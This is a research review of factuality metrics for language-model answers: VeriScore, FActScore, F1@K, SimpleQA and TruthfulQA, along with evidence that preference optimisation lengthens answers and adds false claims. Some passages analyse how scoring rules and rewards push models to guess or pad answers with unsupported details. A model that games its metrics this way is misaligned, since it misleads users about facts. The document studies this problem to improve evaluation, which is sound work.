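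Two tests of VeriScore gave conflicting evidence on whether it undercounts or overcounts errors. Zheng and colleagues ran three older tools on answers that people had already labelled. VeriScore accepted 50% of the unsupported claims, FActScore 47% and SAFE 66%, which suggests that all three undercount errors. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 of VeriScore's labels. Where the two agreed with each other, VeriScore had correctly labelled 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, which suggests that it overcounts errors.

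Amatya and colleagues' sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so their rates imply that VeriScore accepted only about 4% of the unsupported ones. The two teams used different answers, and perhaps different language models and search results, which may explain the gap between 4% and 50%. VeriScore figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

Human labels also vary. The people who checked Zhao and colleagues' biographies agreed well, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *NewsBench* (2026) reports only 0.39 on a similar scale for experts who checked claims in AI-written news. Most of their disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim, such as whether the evidence justified the words "most states". Biographies are thus an easy case, and a difference of a few points between two models is harder to trust on subjects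 where even experts disagree.

### One pair of answers and two rankings

Let $T$ be the number of checkable claims in an answer and $S$ the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is the share of claims with support:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, point out that a model could get very high precision by stating only the one fact it is most confident about. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also measure recall at $K$, which shows how close an answer comes to giving $K$ supported claims. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

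$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad \text{F1@K} = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

Suppose an SFT model's biography of Oelrich contains 10 claims, 8 of them true, and the preference-optimised model's contains 20, 15 of them true. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers being compared, which is 15 here. If the checker makes no mistakes, the results are as follows.

| Measure | SFT answer | Preference-optimised answer | Better answer |
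|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 75% | SFT |
| False claims | 2 | 5 | SFT |
| True claims | 8 | 15 | Preference-optimised |
| Recall at 15 | 0.53 | 1.00 | Preference-optimised |
| F1@15 | 0.64 | 0.86 | Preference-optimised |

The most useful measure depends on what the reader wants to do with the answer. Someone who wants to quote one fact about Oelrich needs to know the risk per claim, which is 20% for the SFT answer and 25% for the other. An editor publishing the whole biography has to find and correct every error, so the number of false claims matters more. The longer answer is better for a historian who wants leads and will check each one, because it supplies 15 useful facts instead of 8.

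The longer answer has seven more true claims and three more false ones. It is better overall if a false claim does less than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as much harm as a true claim does good. Kang and colleagues' reward for biographies, which gives 2 points for a true claim and −3 for a false one, sets this ratio at 1.5. It would give the SFT answer 10 points and the longer one 15.

F1@K also combines accuracy and detail, but the balance depends on $K$. When an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to

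$$\text{F1@K} = \frac{2S}{T + K}$$

With $K$ at 8 or lower, the SFT answer scores 0.89 and the longer answer 0.86. At 9 or higher, the longer answer scores better. Song and colleagues used values of $K$ from 11 for everyday chatbot requests to 32 for a set of factual prompts. Because they took the median over all the models in the test, adding a few models that write long answers would raise $K$ and lower the scores of short answers. Amatya and colleagues found that using a different set of models could change the F1@K of identical answers by more than 0.1.

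Researchers also use different formulas under the same name. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims instead of all claims, which would lower $K$ to 11.5 for this pair and raise the SFT answer's score from 0.64 to 0.74. Rajendhran and colleagues, as well as Huang and Chen, calculate recall by dividing the total number of claims in an answer by $K$, so even false claims improve recall. With $K$ at 15, the SFT answer scores 0.73 under that version. The longer answer scores 0.86 either way, so its lead shrinks from 0.22 to 0.13.

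Training a model to maximise F1@K could also encourage guessing. Until an answer has $K$ supported claims, adding another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is higher than $S/(T+K)$, which is half the current score. That threshold is 32% for the SFT biography, so adding a claim that is more likely to be false than true can still raise the expected score.

Real models can also rank differently on precision and F1@K. Bang and colleagues cite SAFE results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5 out of 100. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, at 95.0.

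Neither measure accounts for how important an answer's facts are. Fifteen minor details about Oelrich's school years would count as much as fifteen facts about her career. Liu and colleagues replaced $K$ with a list of reference facts for each question, taken either from well-rated human answers or from claims that several strong models made and the researchers' checker confirmed. Recall is then the share of listed facts that the answer contains. An answer can no longer reach full recall with trivia alone, though the results depend on how complete the list is.

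### Short answers and the effect of abstaining

Short questions avoid most of these problems because each answer contains only one claim. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one indisputable answer each. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers checked 300 of these grades and disagreed with two.

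Under these rules, a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. If Oelrich was born in 1884, "I'm not certain, but I believe it was 1886" is graded incorrect, while "I don't know" is graded not attempted. Wei and colleagues also kept only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. SimpleQA scores therefore understate how often a model is right about ordinary questions, although they can still show which of two models is right more often about obscure facts.

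The three grades give measures similar to those for long answers. The share of all questions answered correctly shows how much useful information the model provides, and the share answered incorrectly shows how many errors a user will encounter. Accuracy on attempted questions shows how likely any one answer is to be wrong, but a model can improve it without learning anything.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on 40 questions and a 10% chance on another 60.

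| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | 38 | 62 | 0 | 38% |
| Declines the 60 harder questions | 32 | 8 | 60 | 80% |

The model's factual knowledge is the same in both rows. Its accuracy on attempted questions more than doubles because it stops answering the questions it usually gets wrong. Declining questions at random would leave the expected accuracy at 38%, so an increase shows that the model can identify which answers are doubtful, but not that it has more knowledge.

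Amatya and colleagues saw a small version of this effect when they applied FLAME, Lin and colleagues' method for making training more factual, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the number of correct answers fell from 34 to 32. The model declined 39 more questions and made 37 fewer mistakes.

Abstention can also change which of two models looks better. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, GPT-4o answered nearly every question and got 38% of them right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions and got 29% of the full set right, but it was correct on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, Claude has the higher total when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.4 points.

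Wei and colleagues also report an F-score that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions. It has the same form as F1@K, with the number of questions in place of $K$, so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so its threshold was about 19%. The researchers acknowledge that the F-score rewards guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead.

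### True answers that tell the reader nothing

SimpleQA tests obscure facts, while TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, which probably appear many times in its pretraining text. A model could learn to reject the myth that coughing stops a heart attack and still invent Oelrich's birth year, so a better TruthfulQA score is weak evidence that a model invents fewer details in biographies.

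When models write their own answers, TruthfulQA's truthful score counts an answer as true if it states nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as true. The truthful-and-informative score also requires the answer to give some information relevant to the question. The two scores diverge when a model often abstains or gives evasive answers.

Ouyang and colleagues told both the SFT model and InstructGPT to say "I have no comment" if in doubt. The SFT model then beat InstructGPT on one score and lost on the other because 64% of its answers were true but uninformative, compared with 29% of InstructGPT's.

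Amatya and colleagues found a similar split with another method, FactGRPO, which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers for both the number and the share of their claims that are supported. They graded TruthfulQA answers using SimpleQA's three categories.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.6% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| The same model after FactGRPO | 23.1% | 40.1% | 36.8% |

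After FactGRPO, the model gave fewer false answers but also far fewer correct ones. If every unattempted question counted as true, its truthful score would rise from about 52% to 60%, even though its share of correct answers fell by 18 points. Replacing the AI judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, so these grades are less dependable than SimpleQA's usual ones, but the large drop in correct answers remained.

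The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which Li and colleagues used, does not need a judge. However, the model has to choose one of the listed answers, so the test cannot show whether its written answers have become more evasive.

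## Whether preference optimisation adds false claims or mainly adds length

A model that writes longer answers will usually make more false claims, even if each claim is as likely to be true as before. While developing their FLAME method, Lin and colleagues counted true and false claims before and after DPO, and found that DPO lengthened the answers and added false claims on all three of their tests. Whether a smaller share of the claims was true after DPO depends on the test and, in one case, on which average is used.

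### Llama 2 before and after DPO

The SFT model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. It was also trained on 1,630 examples of how to grade answers from 1 to 5, so that it could grade its own. For each of about 20,000 new instructions, the model wrote four answers and graded each one three times. Lin and colleagues paired the answer with the highest average grade, as the preferred answer, with the lowest-graded one, as the rejected answer. After dropping ties, they had 18,454 pairs for DPO.

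No person judged these pairs. The grading instructions give points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and insight, but not for accuracy, although they do require a five-point answer to reflect expert knowledge. The same model wrote and judged the answers, so it was poorly equipped to notice a wrong date it had made up.

The test prompts were requests for biographies of 183 people, 241 general instructions that the SFT model had classed as needing facts (Alpaca-Fact), and 141 knowledge questions from the FAVA collection. The counts came from FActScore, without its usual penalty for short answers.

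| Test | Model | Reported precision | True claims | False claims | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 1,221 |
| Biographies | SFT + DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 1,494 |
| Alpaca-Fact | SFT | 38.6% | 16.7 | 29.0 | 969 |
| Alpaca-Fact | SFT + DPO | 41.6% | 22.9 | 34.6 | 1,586 |
| FAVA | SFT | 54.4% | 21.2 | 25.8 | 912 |
| FAVA | SFT + DPO | 52.9% | 28.1 | 26.8 | 1,540 |

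An AI judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's 73% of the time on general instructions. When asked for famous actors who started on Broadway, the SFT model only listed names, while the DPO model added details about each actor. Adding detail led to errors when the subject was obscure. For the rare name Marianne McAndrew, the DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the SFT model wrote a fairly short one.

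SFT reduced accuracy more than DPO did. The pretrained model, given five example biographies in its prompt, reached 53.1% precision with 13.5 false claims per biography. SFT lowered precision by 8.4 points and doubled the number of false claims, and DPO then lowered precision by another 2.4 points.

Lin and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on a second SFT model, trained with the pretrained model's own answers to fact-based instructions. Precision again fell on biographies, from 49.5% to 46.3%, and rose on Alpaca-Fact, from 41.4% to 43.9%. On FAVA it rose slightly, from 54.2% to 55.0%, whereas the table shows a small drop for the first model.

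The "false" labels on claims outside biographies should be treated with some caution, because FActScore was built for biographies and nobody has carefully tested it on such varied prompts. The classifier that selected Alpaca-Fact also labelled a request to solve a cubic equation as fact-based when it sorted the training instructions. FActScore may also count offers of further help and other remarks that Wikipedia cannot support as errors, and longer answers have more room for such remarks.

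Llama-2-Chat, which Meta built on the same pretrained model, did worse on biographies than either model in the table. Its precision was 33.2%, with 23.4 true and 43.6 false claims. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that standard training encourages hallucination even with proprietary data. However, it is weak evidence about preference optimisation, because Meta used its own data for both SFT and preference optimisation, and the gap could have arisen at either stage. The result can also depend on the SFT model used for comparison. In Tian and colleagues' biographies, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat had higher precision than their SFT model.

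### Two averages that disagree

On FAVA, reported precision fell from 54.4% to 52.9% after DPO. But pooled precision, the mean number of true claims divided by the mean number of all claims, rose from 45% (21.2 of 47.0) to 51% (28.1 of 54.9). The results differ because the reported score weights every answer equally, while the pooled figure weights every claim equally.

An invented pair of questions shows how the two can move in opposite directions.

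| Model | Claims true on question A | Claims true on question B | Average of the two answers | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8 of 10 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 55% | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| SFT + DPO | 21 of 30 (70%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 52.5% | 35 of 70 (50%) |

Precision falls by 10 points on question A and rises by 5 on question B, so the average over the two answers falls. But precision over all claims pooled together rises, because the answer to question A is still the more accurate of the two and has tripled in length. It now supplies 30 of the 70 claims, up from 10 of 50.

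If answer $i$ has $T_i$ claims and precision $P_i$, and bars mark averages over answers, then

$$\frac{\sum_i T_i P_i}{\sum_i T_i} = \bar{P} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T, P)}{\bar{T}}$$

The covariance is negative when answers with more claims tend to be less accurate. On FAVA, the pooled figure was 9.3 points below the reported one before DPO and 1.7 points below it afterwards. The SFT model's longer answers must therefore have been much less accurate than its shorter ones, and DPO nearly removed that difference, possibly because it mostly lengthened answers to questions the model could answer well. The published averages are not enough to confirm this explanation.

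The average over answers suits a reader who wants to know how reliable a single reply will be, while the pooled figure suits someone who collects claims from many answers. On biographies and Alpaca-Fact, the two figures differ by at most about 2 points and move in the same direction.

### Why reward models favour long answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the growth in length to the reward model. They trained reward models on three public preference datasets, then ran PPO from SFT versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama. The first dataset, WebGPT, contains people's judgements of answers to open questions. The second, Stack, ranks technical answers by upvotes. The third, RLCD, has synthetic labels, because a language model was told to write better and worse replies.

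| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length | Mean tokens, SFT to PPO | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56% | 0.72 | 100 to 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 60% | 0.55 | 203 to 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63% | 0.67 | 59 to 94 | 27% |

WebGPT's labellers preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores correlated closely with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that in most of the few pairs they predicted confidently, labellers had preferred the longer answer. The reward model can therefore amplify a weak preference for length, and PPO can amplify it again by maximising that model's score.

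To calculate the last column, they sorted answers into groups $b$ of similar length, each spanning 20 tokens, and compared rewards within each group:

$$\text{gain at equal length} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar{r}_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar{r}_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in a group and $\bar{r}_b$ is a model's mean reward in that group. On WebGPT, this gain was 0.02 of the total 0.82. The exact share is uncertain because few SFT answers were as long as the PPO model's. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

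In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The length reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, a target somewhat above the SFT model's usual length. AI judges preferred answers from PPO with this reward to the SFT model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. PPO with the learned reward models won 58% and 63% of the time. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% and 52%, so PPO on length must have changed more than the number of words. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty blocked repetitive padding, so the easiest way to write more was to add description.

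An example from Singhal and colleagues shows that added description can include new errors. When asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the SFT model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added that the magnetic force between the two metals drives them apart. In fact, the magnet attracts the iron and leaves the aluminium behind. The longer reply is more useful because its answer is correct, but it contains a false claim that the shorter one did not. Singhal and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy, so the example only illustrates how this can happen.

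DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets. On WebGPT, they grew from 100 to 164 tokens. But preference training does not have to lengthen answers. When the researchers balanced the Stack data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, PPO's answers shrank to 148 tokens, well below the SFT model's 203. AI judges preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. Balancing worked less well on RLCD, where answers still grew.

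Developers of recent models correct for this bias in their data. The *Olmo 3* team found that in a fifth of its AI-judged pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For its Instruct model, it kept only chat pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens. This filter lowered scores on some mathematics tests after DPO but led to a better model after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

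### How much of the increase length explains

The number of false claims can rise because an answer makes more claims or because each claim is less likely to be true. With $T_0$ and $P_0$ for the number of claims and the pooled precision before DPO, and $T_1$ and $P_1$ afterwards, the increase in false claims splits into two parts:

$$\Delta F = (T_1 - T_0)(1 - P_0) + T_1 (P_0 - P_1)$$

The first term is the number of extra errors we would expect if the added claims were as accurate as the SFT model's. The second is the effect of the change in precision. The formula gives the following results for Lin and colleagues' counts.

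| Test | Change in false claims per answer | From making more claims | From the change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | +8.2 | +6.5 | +1.7 |
| Alpaca-Fact | +5.6 | +7.5 | −1.9 |
| FAVA | +1.0 | +4.3 | −3.3 |

On biographies, about 80% of the errors DPO added come from saying more. On the other two tests, saying more would have added more errors on its own than DPO did, but higher precision offset some of them.

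The split assumes that the SFT model would have been just as precise in a longer answer. If a model starts with the details it is most likely to get right, a longer SFT biography would also have been less precise, and length would explain more than 80% of the increase, perhaps all of it. But the biographies grew by only 273 characters, so the model may not have run out of details it could get right.

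Other versions of the model show that changing the preference pairs can reduce false claims with little change in length. Lin and colleagues built a fact-checker that looked up each claim in Wikipedia, and ranked answers to fact-based instructions by the share of claims it found correct. They added 3,315 preference pairs from this ranking to the ordinary ones and ran DPO again from the same SFT checkpoint. On Alpaca-Fact, the answers were 4% shorter than after ordinary DPO, with 17% fewer false claims and as many true ones. Biographies were 7% shorter, with 13% fewer false claims and 4% fewer true ones. The fact-checker and FActScore both rely on Wikipedia, so these results may overstate the improvement.

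The full FLAME method combines these pairs with the second SFT model, which learned from the pretrained model's own answers to fact-based instructions. Its biographies contained 25.9 true and 28.5 false claims, compared with 24.6 true and 35.0 false after ordinary training. The AI judge rated the two models' answers about equally on general instructions.

A smaller pilot experiment gives the strongest evidence that preference optimisation can add false claims for reasons other than length. Lin and colleagues had the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write ten biographies of each of 495 people in two ways, from memory and with access to passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They then trained models on these biographies and tested those models without retrieval.

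| Model | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieved passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on biographies from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies with retrieval to those from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

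The biographies written with retrieval were much more accurate, but SFT on them made the model slightly less accurate. Using them as the preferred answers in DPO reduced accuracy far more, producing 47% more false claims and 6% fewer true claims than SFT on the same biographies. If DPO had only made the answers longer at the same precision, both numbers would have risen.

Lin and colleagues explain that the retrieved passages contained facts the model did not know, the same problem seen in fine-tuning on new facts. DPO probably made it worse because the unfamiliar details were always in the preferred responses. The model could lower its loss by writing more such details, whether or not it had any basis for them. When FActScore ranked biographies the model had written from memory, the preferred and rejected biographies drew on the same knowledge, and DPO improved precision.

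This also helps explain why ordinary DPO did much less harm to the 70-billion-parameter model, which wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers. The pilot suggests the risk is greater when the preferred answers come from a more knowledgeable writer, such as a stronger model or an expert with reference books.

### Scores at each stage in open models

Some open releases cover newer models and much larger datasets, and publish a score for each training stage. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from pretrained Llama 3.1 models and applied SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Their version of DPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, so that long answers do not count for more just because they are long. The 7-billion-parameter Think model in *Olmo 3* went through the same three types of training.

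PopQA consists of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The TruthfulQA scores below measure how much probability a model assigns to the true options in a multiple-choice list.

| Test | Model | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Tülu 3, 8 billion | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| PopQA | Tülu 3, 70 billion | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| PopQA | Tülu 3, 405 billion | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
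| PopQA | Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Tülu 3, 8 billion | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Tülu 3, 70 billion | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

DPO had little effect on two of the three Tülu models' scores on PopQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, but lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 2.3 points. Some of that loss may be due to format, because PopQA gave the Tülu models example answers to follow, and Lambert and colleagues note that models can lose points for departing from such a format. The smallest model's length-adjusted win rate in AI-judged chat comparisons rose from 12.4% to 33.5% during DPO, so the preference data changed how it answered much more than how many obscure facts it could recall.

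Olmo's 3.9-point gain on PopQA is harder to explain if unfamiliar facts in preferred answers cause a model to guess. The preferred answers in its DPO data came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so the preferred answers probably contained facts that Olmo lacked. One reason for the gain may be that most of the prompts concerned chat, instructions, mathematics, code and science, where the pairs show how to approach a task more than they supply facts. The scoring may also have helped, because it appears to count a reply as correct if the expected name occurs anywhere in it, which would favour replies that mention several candidates.

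TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 and 12 points in the Tülu models. On the same kind of multiple-choice score, Lin and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model rose only from 45.7 to 46.0 after DPO. The preference data may explain the difference, since Lin's model graded its own answers, whereas Tülu's pairs also included answers from other models.

SimpleQA would be a harder test of recall. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model answered 3.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory and 79.2% with search tools. Accuracy from memory is so low that a drop between training stages would be hard to detect, and a comparison with search would mostly measure skill at using tools.

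Neither project's main evaluation suite includes a test that counts false claims in long answers. The scores for each training stage therefore come from short or multiple-choice answers, where extra length has little chance to add errors. These scores show that preference optimisation need not erase factual knowledge, but they don't show whether it adds false claims to long answers such as biographies.

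### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Both releases ended with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, though Olmo's version also included chat prompts scored by an AI judge. This stage changed PopQA scores by at most 0.2 points in the Tülu models and by 1 point in Olmo, and TruthfulQA scores fell by at most 1.1 points.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report a much larger effect. Across six pairs of models, the reasoning models had much higher hallucination rates on TruthfulQA and two other hallucination tests. But four of the six reasoning models were fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own. None of the pairs matches an SFT checkpoint with the same model after reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows that some reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary assistants, but it does not isolate the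 cause.

Their theoretical argument concerns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If the model is right with probability $p$, the training signal is zero in most attempts and large in a few. Relative to its average, the signal's standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is about 10 when $p$ is 1%. Training is then unstable, and the model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rare correct ones. A model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal at all and has no reason to change. Such a reward also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so by the rule for when a guess pays, guessing is always worthwhile.

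The reward also doesn't depend on the steps that lead to the answer. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 got right, and traced most of the errors to false reasoning steps. Their remedy compares each sentence of the reasoning with supplied evidence, raising the reward if the evidence supports the sentence and lowering it if the evidence contradicts it. This reduced hallucination in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. As with DPO, the outcome depended on whether the reward measured the truth of individual statements.

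### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would start from one public SFT checkpoint, such as the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, and train it further in three ways, repeating each with different random seeds. The first would run DPO on ordinary preference pairs. The second would run DPO only on pairs whose two answers are similar in length, as in Olmo's filter. The third would continue SFT on the preferred answers, to show what the model learns from them without the contrast with rejected answers. Every model would then write biographies of famous and obscure people and answer general factual questions.

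Researchers would give both models each prompt once with no length instruction, then again with requests for about 100, 200 and 400 words. This would let them compare answers of similar length about the same person, provided they check that both models write roughly the requested amount. Grouping answers by their natural length could mix up differences between the models with differences in the subjects' fame, because the SFT model may write 1,500 characters only about famous people while the DPO model writes that much about everyone.

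Several training seeds are necessary because the effect may be small. Suppose precision varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 183 biographies per model, the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 2.1 points, nearly as large as the 2.4-point drop that Lin and colleagues found. Using the same people for both models reduces this error, and about 1,600 biographies per model would bring it to 0.7 points even with independent samples. But only repeated training can show how much the result varies between training runs.

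If the DPO models made more false claims than the SFT model only when answer length was not fixed, the added errors would come from length. If they also made more false claims in 200-word answers, without making more true ones, preference optimisation would have made the claims themselves less accurate. If the excess at 200 words disappeared in the models trained on pairs of similar length, the preference for long answers would still be its source, because it would have trained the models to fill space with details they had not learned.

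## How genericness is measured

Counts of false claims do not show whether answers have become generic, and ordinary quality scores can miss it too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scores for individual outputs cannot detect sameness across outputs, because near-identical outputs may each be good.

### Ratings of vague answers

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) introduced a human rating of specificity for their chatbot Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, and several later studies used the same rating. Five people judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, if someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific.

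To show why raters need to be asked both whether a reply is sensible and whether it is specific, the researchers built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible and none specific. For DialoGPT, a neural chatbot, the figures were 62% and 39%.

Raters often disagree about whether a reply is specific. Their agreement on Meena's replies was 66%, or 0.30 after correction for chance. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) reports similar raw agreement (66.5%) and a chance-corrected score of 0.45. Raters marked 69% of human replies to Meena's test prompts as specific, so a model does not need to reach 100% to match people.

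The wording of the question also matters. It asks whether a reply is specific to its context, not how much the reply tells the reader. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who asks how to throw a ball and is told to pick it up and then throw it. That reply is specific to the question but nearly useless. The paper adds a rating for interestingness and also measures informativeness, the share of all replies that carry information about the world that known sources support. Similarly, "Marta Oelrich worked in the first half of the twentieth century" might pass as specific because it names her. A test for vagueness should measure how much definite information the answer gives.

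General quality ratings are a poor measure of genericness. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), users rated OpenAI's tuned TextDavinci as more fluent, sensible and interesting than the original Davinci, but rated Davinci's replies as the most specific to what they had said.

An AI judge could rate specificity more cheaply than people, but its ratings would need to be checked against theirs. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) found an order bias when they asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more varied. It chose the second set in 87% of pairs, even though they had randomly swapped the order. When they instead had it score each set separately five times and averaged the scores, its choices matched human judges' 80.6% of the time. An AI judge choosing the more specific of two biographies could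 also have this order bias.

### Word rarity and counts of details

Software can estimate specificity from how rare an answer's words are. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, started from a word's inverse document frequency:

$$\text{IDF}(w) = \log \frac{R}{c_w}$$

Here $R$ is the number of replies in a dataset and $c_w$ is the number of those replies that contain the word $w$. They rescaled this to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it over the words in each reply. The table shows scores for some of their system's replies to a law student.

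| Reply | Average word rarity |
|---|---|
| "Oh" | 0.6% |
| "So you are a law student?" | 18.3% |
| "That sounds like a lot of fun" | 18.4% |
| "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test" | 38.5% |
| A string of mostly meaningless words | 71.9% |

The stock compliment scores about the same as the reply that mentions law, and nonsense scores highest.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, tested whether models give a specific answer a higher probability than a broader one that is also true. For example, Ontario and Canada both correctly complete "Toronto is located in". The researchers built more than 20,000 such pairs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The five models they tested, all versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, favored the specific answer 57% to 63% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no preference. Because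 both answers are true, the test separates specificity from accuracy. However, it covers only one-word completions by models that predate chat assistants, so it is weak evidence about whole replies.

Huang and colleagues' data also provide a check on word rarity as a measure of specificity. Choosing the rarer word picked out the more specific answer in 95% of location pairs and 86% of birthplace pairs, but in only 50% to 53% of pairs for occupations, categories and parts of things, which is close to chance. People identified the more specific answer 97% of the time. Rarity is therefore a reasonable guide for place names but not for pairs such as "singer" and "musician".

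Counting names, dates and numbers is more direct. "Born in Riga in 1884" contains two such details, while "Building and teaching both had a place in her life" contains none. But this method counts wrong details as well as right ones. Counting only claims that the evidence supports avoids that problem, but a claim extractor may give a vague claim like "she worked in the twentieth century" the same weight as a specific one like "she was born in 1884". Both counts also rise with length, so a fair comparison requires answers of similar length or counts per 100 words.

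### Answers that would fit many prompts

Early neural dialogue systems often gave the same few replies to different messages. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on film subtitles and found that four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies. Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know". The system chose the most likely reply to each message, and a phrase that suits many messages can be the most likely reply to each without being common overall.

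Their remedy was to subtract a reply's general popularity from its probability as a response to a particular message:

$$s(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

The pointwise mutual information between a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ is $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the reply given the prompt and $p(y)$ is its probability regardless of the prompt. By Bayes' theorem, this equals $\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$, so a reply scores well if it makes the prompt easier to guess.

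Suppose a model could give either of these replies when asked about Oelrich:

| Reply | Probability given the prompt | Probability over all prompts | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She made a lasting contribution to her field." | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.7 |
| "She designed a footbridge in Cēsis." | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 500 | 6.2 |

The model is four times as likely to give the stock reply as the specific one, but the specific reply scores much higher. Li and colleagues also multiplied $\log p(y)$ by a weight $\lambda$, which sets how heavily the score penalises common replies. In this example, the specific reply scores higher whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2.

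When they used the score to choose replies, it sometimes favoured ungrammatical ones, because subtracting $\log p(y)$ penalises ordinary fluent text as well as stock phrases. They therefore applied the penalty only to the first words of a reply and added a term for length.

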